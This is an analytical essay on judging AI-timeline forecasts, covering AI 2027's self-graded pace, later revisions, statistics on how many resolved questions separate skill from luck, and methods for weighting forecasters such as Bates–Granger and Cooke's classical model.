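| 80% time horizon, against a central path of the team's model | – | pace of 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, against the curve shown on the website | – | pace of 0.66 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | – | behind |
| Computation | – | mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |

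The team's headline estimate is that progress went at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They grouped the 15 predictions into categories and combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concern compute, where the scenario did well, but the team thinks compute is a weaker indicator of the pace of AI than capabilities are.

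The choice affects the dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 65% of the pace, that period runs from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 84%, from about May 2027 to July 2028. After adjusting for an expected slowdown in compute and staff growth, the team's range is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

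Results for single items are just as sensitive to the choice of starting point. The team measured SWE-bench progress from a score of 72%, so the best model gained 2.5 of the 13 points forecast in the scenario, or 19%. A commenter under tdo's post recalled that the best score was about 64% when AI 2027 came out. Measured from that score, the best model made about half of the forecast gain.

The time-horizon item has two scores because the published graph did not come from the model, a mistake that titotal found. The graph showed an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025, so commenters treated GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against the scenario. GPT-5 was behind the graph, but it was on pace with the model's own central path.

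A pace of 1.04 for 2025 is still only weak support for that path, because accelerating curves look much like ordinary exponentials early on. The path implies an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. To get there from METR's May reading of 3 hours 6 minutes, the horizon would have to double more than five times in under eight months, or once every six weeks. The team's newer model has its own AI-2027-speed path, built by hand, which implies a horizon of about a year by the same date. So even a December reading would not give the scenario one clear score.

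The team judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace. Some were easy, such as the prediction that AI companies would train models to follow written rules of behaviour, which the team notes they were already doing when the scenario appeared. The team had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals and now puts the lead at zero to two months. Some grades are loose enough for readers to dispute, such as "fairly accurate" for the prediction that AI would begin to function more like an employee.

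The forecasters graded themselves, which should lower confidence in the grades, although there is no obvious leniency in the headline. They led with 65% although two other averages gave 75% and 84%, and they published the 0.66 beside the 1.04. But some of the outcomes are their own estimates. The grade for research speed-up fell mainly because the team lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. The group of people involved is also small. Nikola Jurkovic, who had the earliest median forecast for AI 2027, contributed to both METR's original time-horizon paper and its November update, and Mother Jones lists Cotra as a member of METR's technical staff.

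### The revisions of 2026

The team has since revised its dates several times. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier because agentic coding had advanced faster than the team expected. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put actual progress at 70% to 90% of AI 2027's pace. The median dates for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

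Using METR's November report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to progress is five months ahead of the scenario. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guesses that AI caused 80% of the speedup, so AI alone would have made progress about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.7, times as fast. This result covers a single quantity and cannot be compared directly with the earlier 65%, which combined many.

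METR's estimate also makes it possible to score one of the AI Futures Model's few scoreable forecasts. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, gave a probability below 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92 and a log score of at least 3.2, far worse than the 0.25 and 0.69 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

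A scorer who resolved the question at 1.7 would be grading the model against another estimate, and an uncertain one. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. If AI accounts for the same 80% of the speed-up, its part would be between 1.1 and 2.5 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, and that its index covers tasks that are easy to check. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff claimed to work up to 12 times faster.

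### Situational Awareness after two years

*Situational Awareness*, an essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, combines trend extrapolation with a scenario. It argued from trends in compute and algorithms that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", then described an intelligence explosion and a government takeover of AI development.

An outside reader who runs a public scorecard of Aschenbrenner's essay graded eight of its predictions in mid-2026. Three were on track: models would outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, and investment would climb towards a trillion dollars. Spending was ahead of the essay's forecast. The prediction that open-source models would fade was graded wrong, as the best of them were only three to six months behind the leading closed models in mid-2026.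 The predictions of AGI by 2027 and a formal government AGI project were still open, and the two about superintelligence were too early to grade.

Aschenbrenner's tenfold growth rate is much closer to the 10.7 times that Epoch AI measured than Cotra's 3.6 is. But Aschenbrenner had four more years of data, so the difference reflects the date of the forecast as much as the forecaster.

The count of three correct out of four resolved claims depends on which claims the grader listed, and claims marked "on track" have not yet resolved. The grader also notes two shortfalls that the count doesn't include as misses. AI revenue was well short of the essay's sketch of about $100 billion a year, with the most generous estimate from March 2026 near $60 billion, and the promised feeling of a shocking leap had not arrived. The verdict on open source is also contested. The essay could be read as claiming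 only that the very best models would stay proprietary, which is still true, and one commenter argued that investors clearly see a lasting advantage in closed models. The grader chose the reading that a careful reader would have taken away in 2024, because the essay's advice on locking down laboratories depends on it.

### Extrapolation against intuition

When the AI Futures Project introduced its model in December 2025, its forecasters wrote that their "best guess" was that quantitative trend extrapolation has a better historical record than intuition alone, but they gave no tally of past forecasts. They also praised the record of the earliest compute-based forecasts, which is mixed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, writing around 2000, each predicted AGI in the late 2020s, which is still possible.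 People remember these forecasts partly because they now look good, and nobody has collected the forgotten ones from the same years.

Cotra's algorithm input supports relying on measured trends over judgment, since her adjustment made it less accurate than the measured trend would have been. But in 2022 her intuition led her to move her personal median for transformative AI from around 2050 to 2040, away from her model and towards what most forecasters now expect. The trend rule that matched or beat most participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament was tested mainly on slow-moving quantities.

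The team's own adjustments went in opposite directions. In December 2025, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder with Lifland's inputs, and he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model. Kokotajlo felt that the milestone was less than five years away, but the model gave a later date and he mostly deferred to it. Both now expect an even more capable system in 2027. If they are right, the model's forecast was too late, Kokotajlo's instinct was more accurate than the model, and Lifland's adjustment made his forecast worse.

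Experts relying on judgement did no better than the model on the speed-up at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. thezvi says he was not surprised, but he gives no earlier numerical forecast that could be scored.

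The comparison is also hard because extrapolations contain so much judgement. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months.

The team's newer extrapolation works the same way. It assumes that the speed-up AI gives programmers, minus 1, doubles every five months, and it projects when the speed-up will reach 20 times. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 times in August 2026 gives May 2028, because growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings. Anthropic's staff survey put the speed-up at 4 times, which gives autumn 2027. A METR experiment found 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thinks is too low, and the upper figure gives May 2029.

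## How many resolved questions does it take to tell skill from luck?

Most of the AI records in the last two sections cover only one to about ten outcomes. A scorer can turn any of them into weights, but a method that did well on a handful of questions may just have been lucky. Simple probability theory gives a rough idea of how many questions it takes to rule out luck.

### Updating weights one question at a time

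In the earlier example, Bayes' rule turned a single resolved question into weights of 0.70 and 0.30. For a longer record, the scorer applies the rule again after each question, with p_k as the probability that method k gave to what happened:

new w_k = w_k p_k / Σ_j w_j p_j

Suppose one method gave 70% and then 60% to the outcomes that occurred on two questions, while a rival gave 30% and then 80%. Multiplying each method's probabilities gives 0.42 and 0.24, so if the methods started with equal weights, their new weights are 0.64 and 0.36. These weights depend only on the ratio of the products, 1.75 to 1. The natural logarithm of that ratio, 0.56, is the gap between the two methods' total log scores.

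Each new question raises or lowers this running total, which is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A scorer who wants odds of 20 to 1 (a weight of about 95%) before trusting one method over another needs a total of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats.

### How quickly the evidence builds up

Suppose that events happen 60% of the time, and that one method always forecasts 60% while another always forecasts 50%. When an event happens, the better method's lead in total log score grows by ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.182. When it doesn't, the lead shrinks by 0.223. The average gain per question is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about 0.020 nats, so the expected lead reaches 3.0 nats after about 150 independent questions.

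The table repeats the calculation for other pairs of methods. In each row, the better method gives the true frequency.

| Better method | Worse method | Expected evidence per question | Questions for an expected 20 to 1 | Questions for a 90% chance of at least 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 0.005 nats | 590 | 1,600 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.020 nats | 150 | 400 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.092 nats | 33 | 80 |
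| 90% | 50% | 0.368 nats | 8 | 18 |

The last column is the safer guide because the total fluctuates by chance. After 150 questions in the 60% against 50% case, the better method has only about an even chance of having reached 20 to 1, and the worse method is ahead about one time in ten. Halving the gap between the methods roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a tournament that the mathematics department at York runs for football World Cups. Everyone submits probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for each match. The 2022 World Cup had 64 matches, which is probably too few to show which of two colleagues is the better forecaster if their probabilities differ by about ten percentage points.

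Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, got similar results scoring forecasts by squared error. He simulated tournaments of 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. When one forecaster's probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points and another's by 15, the more accurate forecaster got the better score 78% of the time. This rose to about 90% when the gap between them was 10 points instead of five.

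The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament pulled ahead of the superforecasters much faster than any row of the table would suggest, by 65 to 1 after four questions, or about one nat per question. A few events that both groups thought unlikely can produce a lead this large. On the olympiad question, the specialists gave 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. If 8.6% had been exactly right, the specialists could have expected to gain about 0.05 nats from the question, but they gained 1.3 because an AI did win gold.

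The calculations so far also assume that one of the two methods is right. Suppose the true frequency is 60%, but one method always gives 50% and the other always gives 70%. The two are almost equally inaccurate, so on average the evidence barely favours either. But each question shifts the odds a lot, and after 100 questions Bayes' rule will favour one method by 20 to 1 or more almost half the time. The favoured method is nearly equally likely to be either one, while the plain average of the two forecasts is 60%, the true frequency.

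### Questions that resolve together

One jump in AI capability can resolve many benchmark questions at once, as may have happened with the four AI questions of 2022. The usual correction starts from the variance of an average. Suppose n scores each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. Their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, whereas the average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. The effective number of questions, meaning the number of independent questions that would carry as much information, is therefore

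n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between questions (ρ) is 0.5, 15 questions count as about 1.9 independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, 38 questions, the number that had resolved in the 2022 tournament, count as about 3.1. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number of questions (n_eff) can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, a thousand benchmark questions would still count as fewer than two.

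These values of ρ are assumptions, and the true values could be quite different. The 2022 tournament also covered climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons, so 0.3 may be too high for its full set of questions. Measuring the correlation between benchmark scores would not be enough to estimate ρ, because newer models do better on nearly every benchmark and forecasters already expect that. ρ depends on whether the gap between two forecasting methods' scores on one question predicts the gap on another. Estimating this would take several years of forecasts from the same methods, with a number of questions in each year.

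The errors on the four AI questions of 2022 were all in the same direction, which suggests a high ρ. But the errors in AI Digest's survey were in both directions, which suggests that benchmark surprises can differ within a single year.

A scorer can use the effective number of questions to discount Bayesian evidence. For the four AI questions, ρ = 0.5 gives n_eff = 1.6, which is 40% of four, so the evidence shrinks from 4.2 nats to 1.7 and the odds fall from 65:1 to about 5:1. The experts' weight is then 84%, compared with 98% if the four questions were independent and 74% if there were only one. This adjustment is a rule of thumb, and its result depends heavily on ρ, which nobody has measured.

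Correlation between questions can make a track record grow slowly. Suppose 15 AI questions with ρ = 0.5 resolve each year, and one year's surprises are independent of the next year's. The record then grows by about 1.9 effective questions a year. Telling the 80% method from the 60% method takes 33 independent questions, so it would take about 18 years. Telling the 60% method from the 50% method would take about 80 years.

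### The best of many forecasters

So far the comparison has been between two methods chosen in advance. In practice, people often notice a forecaster because of a good record, which means they have already picked the best of a large group. Among 20 forecasters with no skill, whose scores differ only by chance and follow a normal distribution, the best will on average score about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. If each takes a test that an unskilled forecaster passes 5% of the time, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

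Bayes' rule allows for this if the scorer includes everyone who took part. Suppose 19 of the 20 always give 50%, one always gives the correct probability, 60%, and all start with equal weight. Odds of 20 to 1 over each rival give the best forecaster only about half the total weight. To reach 20 to 1 over the other 19 combined, the forecaster needs odds of 380 to 1 over each, which takes about 295 questions instead of 150. Someone who hears only about the winner will leave out the other 19 and be convinced by far too little evidence.

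The 20 entrants can be methods as well as people. Each version of a timelines model is a separate entrant, and so is each curve that someone could have fitted to METR's time horizons. With 20 such methods, one may well match the next year's data by luck.

Even when forecasters differ in skill, the winner is often not among the best. Aldous simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won. These top contestants gave nearly the same probabilities, so they scored nearly the same, as if they were a single entrant. The less accurate contestants erred in many different ways, and by luck a few erred mostly in the direction of the actual outcomes.

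A simpler case shows why errors affect the score so little. If every true probability is 50%, a perfect forecaster scores exactly 25 over 100 questions, where lower is better. Someone who picks 40% or 60% at random each time has an expected score of 26 with a standard deviation of about 1, and beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. In a contest with hundreds of such people, some are almost certain to beat the perfect forecaster.

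The result depends on how accurate the field is. When Aldous raised the range of errors to between 15 and 45 points, better forecasters won more often, although the winners were still less concentrated among the very best than one might guess. He also assumed that contestants err independently, which he considers unrealistic because people judging the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. Most forecasters in 2022 erred in the same direction on AI. When that happens, a forecaster who leans the other way can win by a wide margin because of that one difference of opinion.

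Cotra's third place in AI Digest's survey calls for some of the same caution. If none of the 421 respondents had any skill, the third-best would still score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean by chance. Her earlier work gives other reasons to think she has skill, but the ranking adds less evidence than it seems to.

### One famous call

Forecasters often become well known by predicting one dramatic event that others missed. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them. People who overreact to a signal or trust their instincts predict them more often, so they are more likely to be right when one happens. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* reports Fang's warning that "forecasters of the year" awards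 may go to a procession of cranks.

Denrell and Fang supported the argument with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. The blog post *That guy who called the big one? Don't listen to him* describes the survey test. Denrell and Fang took forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall, and the one with the most correct extreme predictions had by far the worst record.

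Suppose a certain kind of breakthrough happens in one year out of 20. A careful forecaster gives it 5% every year, and a bold one gives it 60%. In the year it happens, the careful forecaster's Brier score is 0.90 and the bold one's is 0.16, so the bold one looks more skilled. Over all 20 years, the careful forecaster averages 0.05 and the bold one 0.35.

The problem comes from scoring forecasts only when the event happens. A forecaster who expects this is penalized (1 − p)² if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so they do best by always forecasting 100%, whatever they believe. A proper scoring rule then no longer rewards honesty. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) makes this point about disasters. If the public examines forecasts only after a catastrophe, it becomes worthwhile to always predict one. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that even sorting forecasts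 by outcome introduces a bias, because well-calibrated forecasters will appear to have underestimated the extreme events.

AI questions produce the same bias even when nobody intends it, because many are about whether something will happen by a distant date. These can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the deadline. Suppose ten milestones each have a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2030, spread evenly over the years 2026 to 2030. A bold forecaster gives each one 90%, and a careful one gives the correct 50%. By the end of 2027, two will have happened on average, and the bold forecaster's Brier score on those two is 0.01, against 0.25 for the careful one. By the end of 2030, five will have happened on average, and the bold forecaster's score over all ten is 0.41, while the careful one's is still 0.25.

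The Forecasting Research Institute's panel questions about the end of 2026 are open to the same bias, because before that date forecasts can only be proven too low. Early tallies will therefore make forecasters who expect fast progress look better than they are. A scorer can avoid this by choosing the questions and the scoring date in advance, and by asking forecasters for a probability at each intermediate date.

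### How long skill lasts in large tournaments

The Good Judgment Project provides better evidence that forecasting skill exists. It was one of five university teams in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the United States intelligence community. The questions concerned world politics and economics, and most resolved within months. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 of the project's forecasters, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions over two years and attempted 121 questions each on average.

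The researchers standardized the scores within each question, so that nobody gained by choosing easy ones. They then calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people score across questions. Alpha was 0.88, where a value near zero means the differences between people are luck and a value near 1 means they are stable.

Mellers and colleagues also tested how early skill shows. They picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, of which forecasters had attempted about 15 on average. The two groups still differed by 0.54 standard deviations over the remaining questions. About 15 questions per person were therefore enough to separate the top of a large field from the bottom on average, but not to rank the individuals within each group reliably.

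Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, bring together several measures of persistence.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, two random sets of about 21 questions per person | 0.75 |
| Good Judgment Project, leaderboard ranks in successive seasons | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| Prediction markets, ranks by earnings in successive seasons | 0.25 and 0.18 |
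| Follow-up IARPA tournament, first season, two sets of 94 questions | 0.36 |
| Follow-up IARPA tournament, second season, two halves of the questions | 0.54 |

The correlations vary partly because the comparisons differ. Random halves come from the same period, while successive seasons are a year apart, and people's effort and circumstances change in between. In the follow-up tournament, the first season's volunteers forecast on 14 questions each on average, and the second season's paid participants forecast on about 55. Market earnings also depend on when traders bet and how much, which may be why they persist less.

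Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (AI Impacts, 2019) cites a higher figure from Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. The correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65 across all forecasters, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Some of that consistency may be because the project put its best forecasters together in elite teams, as Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters who worked in teams were more accurate.

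The correlation between seasons also indicates roughly how much of a good record will last. A forecaster who finished two standard deviations above average should expect to finish about 0.8 above average next season if the correlation is 0.4, and about 1.3 above if it is 0.65.

By the Spearman–Brown formula, if a test has reliability R, a test k times as long has reliability kR/(1 + (k − 1)R). Shortening the record from about 21 questions to four therefore reduces the correlation from 0.75 to about 0.36. Even in a tournament where skill was unusually stable, a score on four questions would only weakly predict the score on the next four.

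When an organiser can get a lot more data, Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest starting with thousands of forecasters, asking 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. The Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters in roughly this way. AI forecasting methods can't go through the same selection, because there are only about five of them and few AI questions resolve each year.

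Researchers have looked for ways to judge skill without many resolved questions. One is to score people by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's. Like the 2022 tournament's reciprocal scoring, this method is weak when the whole crowd is wrong. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the forecaster with the better score of this kind on 30 questions was also more accurate on other questions in about 65% of comparisons. Another option is the Forecasting Research Institute's short proficiency test. The newsletter post *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says it predicts more than 60% of the variation in people's forecasting performance in other settings. Such a test could help choose participants for a survey or tournament, but it can't evaluate a compute anchor or a fitted curve.

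AI Impacts cautions that the project's evidence concerns geopolitical events at most a few years away, and may not carry over to technology or to longer horizons. The project's questions also ranged widely, from a North Korean nuclear test to Greece's credit rating and Taiwan's presidential election. No single lucky opinion could have helped with all of them, so a consistent record was good evidence of skill. On the four AI questions of 2022, anyone who believed in fast progress would have beaten a doubter every time, so an equally consistent record there would be much weaker evidence of skill.

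## When does weighting by past skill beat equal weights?

Even when one forecaster is known to be more accurate than another, weighting them by skill may not beat a plain average. The average already removes much of the error, and better weights have to be estimated from the same short record that makes skill hard to detect. In practice, simple averages often do as well as weights that should beat them in theory. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after comparing ways of combining forecasts of economic growth in seven countries.

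### Why averages do well

Suppose one method forecasts 2, another forecasts 6, and the answer is 5. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. The mean forecast is 4, and its squared error is only 1. The difference of 4 is the average squared distance of the two forecasts from their mean. In general, the squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their average squared distance from the mean (Weigel, *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*). The mean's squared error is therefore never higher than the forecasters' average squared error, and averaging helps most when forecasters disagree.

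One forecaster may still beat the average, but the user has to know in advance which one. Weigel, who worked at the Swiss weather service, notes that the strengths of weather models change with the place, the quantity being forecast and the starting date. Over many forecasts, the average usually beats any strategy that relies on one model.

Averaging also helps with probability forecasts because many are overconfident, with ranges that are too narrow and centred on the wrong value. Pooling several such forecasts widens the range and partly cancels independent errors. In Weigel's simulations, adding more overconfident models kept improving the score, while models whose ranges were already right gained little from pooling. Even a poor model can improve the pool if its only fault is overconfidence, but a model that lacks relevant information makes the pool worse. Weigel's example is adding a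 seasonal model that cannot reproduce El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, to a set of models that can.

### The best weight for two forecasters

In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weight for two forecasters whose errors average zero. If the errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the weight on the first forecaster should be

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

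and the second gets 1 − w. Take error sizes of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for methods that share data. The product ρσ₁σ₂ is 0.96, so w = 0.48/0.52, or 0.92. The combined forecast then has an error variance of 1.00, compared with (1 + 1.44 + 1.92)/4 = 1.09 under equal weights. The best weights reduce the error variance by about 9%, and they barely improve on using the better forecaster alone.

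This calculation assumes that the scorer knows σ₁, σ₂ and ρ, but in practice the scorer has to estimate the weight from n resolved questions. A weight that differs from the best one by d adds 0.52d² to the error variance, where 0.52 is the variance of the difference between the two forecasters' errors. Averaged over the possible samples, this adds about 1/n of the best variance. The estimated weight therefore beats equal weights only if 1.00 × (1 + 1/n) is below 1.09, which requires more than about 11 independent questions. With 11 questions, the estimate typically misses the best weight of 0.92 by about 0.4 in either direction, so it could easily be 0.5 or above 1.

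The break-even number depends on how much the forecasters differ. In each row of the table, the better method has an error size of 1.

| Error size of the other method | Correlation | Best weight on the better method | Error variance, equal weights | Error variance, best weights | Questions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 40 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 11 |
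| 1.2 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 6 |

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the exact penalty for estimating the weight is 1/(n − 2) instead of 1/n, which adds two questions to each figure in the last column. Weighting five methods requires estimating four numbers, so the penalty is about 4/n, and the break-even for the same 9% gain would rise from 11 questions to about 43. If a year of AI questions carries as much information as 1.9 independent ones, as in the last section's example, collecting the equivalent of 11 independent questions takes about six years and collecting 43 takes about 23.

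Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis argued in 2009 that this estimation error explains the puzzle. They advised those who do estimate weights to ignore the correlations and weight each forecaster in inverse proportion to its average squared error. In the example, this gives the better forecaster a weight of 0.59 and yields an error variance of 1.05. That is about two-fifths of the possible gain, but the weight fluctuates much less between samples. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, derives the same inverse-variance weights for independent errors. He warns that when forecasters supply their own variances, the method works only if those who claim small errors are also well calibrated. In his data, they generally are not.

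Weighting forecasters wrongly can increase error more than weighting them correctly reduces it. If the scorer mistakes the worse forecaster for the better one and swaps their weights, the error variance rises to 1.37, which is 0.28 above equal weights. Correct weights would have reduced it by only 0.09 relative to equal weights. This three-to-one ratio holds for any two unbiased forecasters, so a scorer who uses these weights has to identify the better one more than three times in four to beat equal weights on average. Weigel reports a similar asymmetry from a simulation of two climate models.

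### Forty years of seasonal forecasts

Weigel tested these ideas on real forecasts from two computer models, one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and one from the British Met Office. Both predict average summer temperature a month ahead, and their hindcasts covered 1960 to 2001. At each point on a global grid, he chose the weights that would have given the best log score.

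Combining the two models with equal weights gave substantially more skilful forecasts than either model alone, and weights based on all 40 years of hindcasts improved on equal weights. When Weigel based the weights on fewer years, they became less certain and the average skill fell. With under 20 years of hindcasts, the weighted forecasts were worse than the equally weighted ones.

The experiment had to estimate only one weight per grid point, because the two weights add up to one. Weighting by past skill therefore needed roughly 20 outcomes per estimated weight to match equal weights, in the same range as the table above. The conditions were also favourable: the models were fixed code, they forecast the same quantity, and summers a year apart are nearly independent.

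### Cooke's classical model

Engineers and public health agencies often need a number that nobody has measured, such as how far a radioactive plume would spread. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a way to weight experts on such questions, at Delft University of Technology. Each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for every quantity. Each expert also answers about ten test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst has or will soon get. The analyst uses the test answers to set the experts' weights in a linear pool.

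Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain the two scores behind the weights. The calibration score checks whether true values fall where the expert said they would. Three percentiles divide the possible values into four parts, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If s_k is the share of the M true values that fell in part k, and p_k is the expected share, the analyst calculates

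r = 2M Σ s_k ln(s_k/p_k)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value of at least r. The analyst reads it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and one true value falls below the expert's range, four in the lower half, four in the upper half and one above. Then r is 0.89 and the score is 0.83. For a second expert with three below, two in each half and three above, r is 15 and the score is 0.002. After ten questions, the first expert's score is more than 400 times the second's.

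The score also behaves oddly when there are few questions. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give identical ranges, but one of them gets four medians exactly right. Because an exact hit counts as falling below the median, that expert's score drops from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences of this size.

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is, compared with a flat one over a range that covers every expert's answer plus a margin. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.2, and one whose percentiles are 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. Within a panel, information scores usually differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by factors of thousands or more. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, so a narrow distribution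 can't make up for poor calibration.

Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Cooke's 2022 guide gives three ways to choose the cut-off. The analyst can fix it at a conventional level such as 0.05, set it so low that every expert gets some weight, or take the value that gives the combined forecast the highest score, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. The choice matters because most experts are badly calibrated. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) report in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* that about three-quarters of 530 experts in 49 studies scored below 0.05.

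Cooke avoids scores that add up over questions, such as the Brier score. His guide compares two forecasters who spread their chances of rain evenly from 5% to 95% over 1,000 days. For the first, it rains exactly as often as forecast. For the second, it always rains when the forecast is above 50% and never when it is below. The second has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17, although the probabilities are badly off. Cooke regards this as a fault in the score. A user could equally prefer the second forecaster, who was always on the right side of 50% and only needed to be more confident. The two kinds of score measure different things, so they can lead to opposite weights for the same track records.

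### Does it work on new questions?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 studies conducted between 2006 and early 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of them, and its combined score (calibration times information) was typically 3.4 times as high. But they scored the combinations on the same questions they used to set the weights, which favours performance weighting.

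Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, raised this objection in 2008. He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights from the remaining questions, and used them to forecast the answer to the removed one. Performance weighting beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would win at least that many about 21% of the time.

Cooke answered in *Response to discussants* (2008) with a different test. He took the 13 studies that had at least 16 test questions and usable data, split each study's questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is 0.0047, which is still small. Both figures assume that the comparisons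 are independent, but the two from each study share the same experts.

Cooke also argued that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights, because removing a question favours the experts who answered it badly. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert's weight becomes four times the second's. The combined forecast then gives only a 32% chance to the removed tail, which is the outcome it is tested on.

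The example is weaker evidence than it seems because it assumes an exactly even split. If a score adds up over questions, leaving one out gives the correct expected score for weights based on nine tosses, when averaged over all the ways ten tosses could fall. The calibration score does not add up this way, so the bias Cooke described may well apply to it. But some of the loss Clemen measured was probably real and caused by unstable weights.

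Colson and Cooke then tried every way of dividing the questions in each of their 33 studies into one set for calculating the weights and another for testing them. They favoured using 80% of the questions to calculate the weights, which allows 45 possible splits when a study has ten questions. Cooke and colleagues later extended this test to 49 studies, including the original 33.

| Test | Performance weighting won | Chance of this or better if the methods were equal |
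|---|---|---|
| Same questions for weights and test (Colson and Cooke) | 32 of 33 studies | not a fair test |
| One question left out at a time (Clemen) | 9 of 14 studies | 0.21 |
| Each half predicts the other (Cooke) | 20 of 26 comparisons | 0.005 |
| 80% of questions predict the rest (Colson and Cooke) | 26 of 33 studies | 0.0007 |
| The same test, more studies (Cooke and colleagues) | 42 of 49 studies | 0.0000002 |

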